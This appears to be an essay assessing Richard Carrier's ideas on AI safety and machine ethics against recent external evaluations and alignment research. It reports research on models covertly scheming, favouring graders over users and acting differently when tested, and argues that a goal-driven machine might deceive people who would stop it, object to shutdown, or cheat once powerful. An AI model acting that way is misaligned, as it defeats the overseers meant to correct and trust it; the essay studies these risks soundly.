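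Outside evaluators can tell the public what they find, but even this has limits. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, asked for the full version and did not get it. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), he replied that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy.

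In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, on narrower terms. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and the nonprofit Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics complained that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that Apollo had to involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff who were not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise.

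A better system would combine the authority Carrier proposed with METR's independence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes some way towards this by recommending continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear routes for escalating concerns. Such a system would cost far more than Carrier imagined. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, which is 284 times the annual pay of his Siri monitor.

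### Whether working models have made safety easier

Carrier was right that researchers would learn a great deal once they had something to test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) recounts how its researchers showed in 2024 that leading models in controlled settings could scheme, meaning that they covertly pursued goals their developers had not intended. In 2025 Apollo worked with OpenAI to measure how well training reduced scheming. The two organisations also found that as a model gets more reward-based training, it can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. Theorists in 2011 might have guessed at this tendency but could not have measured it.

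Yet AI systems are harder to test than ships, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues against waiting for a finished model, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. This favours Carrier's advice to monitor each step of a project over his suggestion that most safety research could wait until AGI existed.

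Working AI models have also made it easier to build more powerful ones. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Carrier expected AGI to help make AGI safe, but he did not consider that it might help its developers at least as much to make the next machine more capable.

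Testing has not yet brought researchers near the later stages of his plan, either. Apollo wants developers to be able to show that training did not reward a model for subverting them, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Its pilot at OpenAI is examining these claims for selected models. Even if all of them held, they would be good evidence that a model was not working against its developers, but far from proof that it was friendly.

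## What Carrier would build into a machine's goals

In 2011 Carrier told Kruel a good deal about how to restrain a machine but almost nothing about what goals it should have. He again used Siri as his example. Apple could cap its processing space, which he said "costs nothing in practical terms", and could write its software so that it could do only certain things, however sentient it became. To find the right limits, he suggested imagining that an army of human hackers had broken into Siri at the source and could run it from a million terminals. The damage they could do would show which safeguards were missing. He thought the most obvious safeguard was to make it impossible for Siri to rewrite its own core software.

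The hacker exercise is useful because nobody has to guess the machine's motives. But the hackers are human, so they would miss anything that only a cleverer mind would think of. That hardly mattered for Siri in 2011, but it would matter for the massively superhuman machines Carrier expected later.

The ban on rewriting core software is more ambitious, since it would block the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. To work, it would also have to stop the machine from writing a separate, better AI, which it could do without changing its own code. Today, a strict ban would deprive developers of much of the help that AI gives them in building new models.

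By 2025 Carrier was more sceptical about containment. In a comment under his own blog post, he wrote that "you cannot box an AI" and that anyone who thinks they can is too dangerous to develop one. He worried mainly that a machine that lacks information will draw more false conclusions about what it ought to do. He presented this as a disagreement with people who fear extinction, although MIRI also argues against boxing.

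A cap on processing space does not keep a machine ignorant, so Carrier could defend his old limits and still object to boxing. But if no box can contain an AI, it is hard to see why restrictions on Siri's software would keep working once Siri was clever enough to look for a way around them. If such restrictions can't be relied on, the machine's goals matter much more.

### From a research proposal to a starting set of values

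In his 2011 answers, Carrier's only proposal about a machine's goals was to fund research on moral thinking, and he listed no values. According to the written summary of his later video interview with Adam Ford, he wanted developers to build in ethics from the start and described himself as a moral realist, someone who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If the summary is accurate, he had moved away from his earlier plan to limit AGI first and make it friendly afterwards.

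Carrier's 2025 comment is better evidence because he wrote it himself. He said that anyone pursuing AGI must take seriously how they program its "starting value-set". Those values constrain what the machine can rationally decide to do, and a bad set could permanently trap it in irrational decisions. He compared choosing them to designing a car or an oil refinery, where mistakes do serious harm but don't end the world.

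Carrier's position here is close to the Institute's, except on the size of the danger. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also stress how hard it is to specify what we want. Carrier's moral philosophy suggests a way around that problem, because he thinks a rational machine could work out most of the right values for itself.

### Moral facts as facts about wants

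Carrier's paper *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes* (2025) has a short central argument:

1. True moral facts are the imperatives that override all other imperatives.
2. For any rational agent, there are always true hypothetical imperatives that override all others.
3. So for any rational agent, there are always true moral facts.

A hypothetical imperative tells an agent what to do given some goal. Surgeons ought to sterilise their instruments, for example, because they want their patients to live. Carrier thinks every true "ought" works like this. Saying you ought to do something means you would do it if you knew the relevant facts and reasoned about them without error. You can therefore be wrong about what you ought to do, just as a surgeon can be wrong about hygiene. The desires are also facts about the world. Carrier argues that a future brain scan could detect a person's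 feelings and opinions, regardless of what anyone else thinks of them.

He defends the first premise by arguing that if something else overrides your morality, you ought to do that instead, so your morality was not a true account of what you ought to do. The second premise could fail if a rational agent had no goals, or if some imperative outranked the hypothetical ones. Immanuel Kant thought he had found such an imperative, which binds people whatever they want. Carrier replies that Kant could give people a reason to obey it only by appealing to something they do want, a sense of their own inner worth.

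Benjamin Cain (2016), in *Against Richard Carrier’s Case for Natural Morality*, complained that this reduces morality to instrumentalism, or learning how to get what we most want. This is a reasonable objection to the first premise, which is true only if "moral" means "overriding". Suppose a man wants above all to ruin a rival, and would still want to if he were fully informed. Most people would say that he has a strong motive to do something immoral, but on Carrier's definition he morally ought to ruin the rival.

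In his paper, Carrier accepts this kind of result in principle. He writes that if the true morality turned out to be ruthlessly selfish, disliking it would not make it false. But he denies that it would turn out that way. He distinguishes selfishness from caring about others for one's own good, and argues that cruel and dishonest people end up discontented, with psychopaths as his main example. His answer to Cain's charge therefore depends on human psychology, which a machine may not share.

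The physicist Sean Carroll (2011), in *Moral Realism*, illustrated Carrier's view with the sentence "bears are scary", which is true for you or me but not for Superman. Carroll did not accept the theory, but his example shows why it offers little reassurance about powerful machines. "Murder is self-defeating" might likewise be true for people but false for a superintelligence.

### Intelligence without human goals

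In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). For example, a machine could be far cleverer than any human and want only paperclips.

Moral realism seems to offer a solution, since a superintelligence should be good at discovering moral truths. The philosopher Dung examines two such arguments in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The first is that intelligence and the ability to reason morally depend on each other. Dung rejects this as a misunderstanding of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The second combines moral realism with moral internalism, roughly the view that anyone who judges an act right is thereby motivated to do it.

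Carrier's theory is internalist, because it defines a moral truth about an agent as a truth about what that agent would do if it were informed and rational. But this doesn't protect against a machine with bad goals. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would discover that it ought to make paperclips, and probably that it ought to deceive anyone who might stop it. Carrier's realism and Bostrom's thesis could then both be true, and the machine's first desires would determine almost everything it ought to do.

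That is an inference, but Carrier has conceded much of what it depends on. He wrote under his 2025 post that his thesis would hold even if moral facts differed between individuals. He also allowed that AGI might be an exception to his expectation that rational agents will arrive at compassion and honesty, and said this was why AGI's starting values should be taken seriously.

Carrier thinks such exceptions are extremely rare. If ants became sentient, he argues, people could strike a deal with them despite their different needs, unless the ants could survive only by eating people. Where no deal is possible, he considers "total war" the rational response, and he counts the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films among such cases. But if the Institute was right that almost any goal would make a machine compete with people for energy and matter, even a machine with ordinary goals could come into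 conflict with them.

A reader asked Carrier whether it would be moral for a powerful agent to end humanity if it wanted to, ran no risk in doing so, and would get full and lasting satisfaction from it. Carrier asked why the agent would want that, and called it a lunatic whose behaviour is no guide to what sane agents should do. The reader rightly objected that this did not answer the question. Carrier's theory implies that the answer is yes if the agent is well informed and reasons without mistakes. He could have accepted this and added that we would be equally right to fight back. That position would be consistent, but it would do little to protect us if the machine were stronger.

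### The computer that asks what is worth wanting

Carrier's best argument against this bleak picture is in *The Objective Value Cascade*. Carrier imagines a sentient, perfectly rational computer that wants only to know whether anything is worth valuing. To find out, it needs true information and sound reasoning, so it comes to value knowledge and rationality. It then compares its possible future selves. A self that can be satisfied with its life would refuse to change places with one that cannot, while the other would agree to the change once it understood the difference. So the computer adopts life satisfaction as its fourth value. Similar comparisons lead it to want company, and then compassion, because a mind without compassion misses the pleasure of sharing other people's joys.

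Lance Bush, a graduate student specialising in the psychology of metaethics, objected in the comments that things are valuable only to someone, just as a thing can be taller only than something else. A universe of beings who value staring at walls contains more valuing than an empty one, but Bush did not see why that should make it worth more. Carrier answered that his argument did not depend on value existing apart from valuers. The computer only has to ask its possible future selves which choice they would recommend, and only a self that values something can answer and give reasons.

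This reply works only if the computer has no other desires that it would have to give up. In Yudkowsky's example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder people, Gandhi would judge the pill by his current values, even if he might be glad afterwards that he took it. A machine that already wanted paperclips would have the same reason to ignore a compassionate future version of itself that recommended friendship.

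Carrier comes close to admitting this limit. When a commenter suggested that the computer would make itself a harem of slaves, he replied that it would start with no desire except to choose the best desires, so slaves would not interest it. Developers do not start with such a machine, since training itself can instil a preference for pleasing the grader.

In a 2025 paper, Carrier tries to extend the argument to every rational agent. He argues that such an agent must by definition have the goal of being rational, and from that goal he derives a wish to know what is worth preferring, and eventually compassion and honesty. But a machine built to make paperclips could value good reasoning purely for its results, as a surgeon values clean instruments. Carrier could refuse to call such a machine rational, but it would be just as good at making paperclips.

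The cascade is also unlikely to produce an obedient machine. Carrier thinks it is probably impossible to build sentient robots that like being slaves. Engineers might build robots that love cooking and cleaning, but he expects those robots to bargain for free time and a say in their own lives. Such a robot might refuse a cruel order, which is good. It might also object to being switched off, though in 2011 Carrier relied on people's ability to switch machines off.

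### Why cooperation might not pay

Carrier also has an argument that does not depend on the machine having a conscience. Citing computer models of repeated games, he says the best strategy in any society is to start by cooperating, punish those who cheat, forgive some of them to avoid endless feuds, and stop dealing with repeat offenders to avoid being exploited. He concludes that compassion and honesty, within reason, give an agent the best results on average in any social system.

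A simple example shows what this takes for granted. Suppose two agents earn 3 points each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator earns 5. After each round there is a probability *p* of another, and a victim never cooperates again. The expected totals are:

Always cooperate: 3 / (1 − *p*)

Cheat from the start: 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

Cooperation earns more points whenever *p* is above one half, which fits Carrier's view. Suppose, though, that one agent is a machine powerful enough to take over its victim's resources after cheating and earn 3 points a round alone. Cheating then earns it a total of 5 + 3*p* / (1 − *p*), which is 2 points more than cooperating would, whatever the value of *p*. The machine no longer has the usual reason to be honest, because its victim can't withhold anything the machine needs.

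Carrier could reply that the machine would lose the pleasure of human company, but that is true only if it enjoys human company, which depends on the desires it started with or was able to acquire. By his own account, psychopaths mostly obey the law because they can foresee losing a war with everyone else, and a machine that expected to win would not have that reason.

### Whose informed wishes

Carrier comes closest to describing a machine's moral code in his summary of an earlier post, *How Not to Live in Zardoz*. He argues that a rational AI would try to increase the "empowerment" of all sentient beings, meaning the range of options open to them. It would free someone trapped in a room but leave a prisoner in jail, because a society without a working justice system would lose more freedom than the prisoner gained. This is a reasonable start, but it would need a rule about copies, because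 a machine that could duplicate itself might most easily raise total empowerment by filling the world with free and contented copies of itself.

Carrier's definition of "ought" might be more useful to developers if they applied it to people instead of to the machine. In Carrier's cascade, the machine works out its own informed wishes. If it worked out ours instead, the approach would nearly match the Institute's sketch of an AI that follows the instructions better-informed people would give.

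Carrier does not propose goals for a machine in these writings, but his moral philosophy is relevant to choosing them. He believes that people who were fully informed and reasoned well would agree on most moral questions, because human needs are so similar. If so, a machine serving our informed wishes would have fairly few conflicts to settle. But if informed people often disagreed, its makers would have to decide whose wishes count, and his theory provides no way to do that.
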